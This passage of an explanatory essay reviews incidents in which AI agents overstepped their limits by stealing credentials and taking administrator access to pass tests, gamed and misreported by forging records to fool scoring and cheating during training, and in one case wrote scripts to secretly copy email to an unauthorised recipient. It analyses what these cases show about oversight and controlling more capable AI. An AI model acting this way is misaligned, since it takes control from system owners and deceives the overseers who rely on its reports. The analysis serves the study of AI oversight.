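These events can be read as reassuring because people noticed the agents, stopped them and changed the rules. The agents' apparent aims also support this reading. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic saw no evidence that any of its models had pursued a goal of its own. A Hugging Face employee who helped to investigate the attack thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

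Instrumental convergence only requires an AI to seek power as a means to some other goal. In July, agents trying to get a passing score ended up with stolen credentials and administrator access to some of their developer's computers. Some turned from their own exercises to collecting access that might be useful to the group. Taking over a network to pass a test is less sinister than doing it to rule, but the network's owner loses control of it in either case.

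The reassuring reading also cannot explain why it was so often outsiders who noticed or stopped the problems. Hugging Face ended the attack on its own servers, a cautious volunteer blocked the worst of AISI's cases, and Reuters revealed the German forum incident. In the Medicare case, nobody stopped the agent, and it had finished its work weeks before OpenAI found a record of it.

The evidence about motives is also limited. METR and Redwood agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, which did not include whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The three investigators had six days on site and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what the agent had done. The false records they found were all small trials, apparently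 meant to fool the scoring program rather than people, but the investigators could not rule out having missed better forgeries.

Training probably caused part of the problem. OpenAI found that cheating and forbidden communication increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, and that the training had reinforced some of the cheating. This confirms that developers may reward behaviour they don't want without realising it, but it also suggests that they can reduce such behaviour by changing what they reward. OpenAI now trains models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, though this kind of training may have side effects. In November the company disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure,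 that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist hidden malicious instructions.

### Why the incidents do not test control of a superior mind

The agents were skilled hackers, but they did not generally out-think people. They spent days trying to bypass a check that did not exist, and got in one another's way. They also wrote down what they were doing in words investigators could read. The fact that investigators could understand these agents is weak evidence that people could understand an AI that concealed its reasoning.

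It is just as hard to generalise from the failures to a superintelligence. Testers had switched off many of the usual safeguards, and AISI's testers had deliberately opened a route to the internet. In a fair test of human control, people would use their best defences against a system that was trying to defeat them, and none of these cases had both. Some oversight experiments come closer because they pit an overseer against an opponent, but their models are also far from superintelligent.

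The incidents are better evidence about institutions. Supervising AI as employers supervise staff requires someone to look at the records, pass on warnings and tell the people affected, and OpenAI was late at each step. It could have acted sooner without being cleverer than its agents. The agents' speed is a harder problem, because hundreds of them can do a great deal in the 30 minutes staff now have to judge an alert. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, and it eventually wants severe alerts to shut systems down without waiting for a person.
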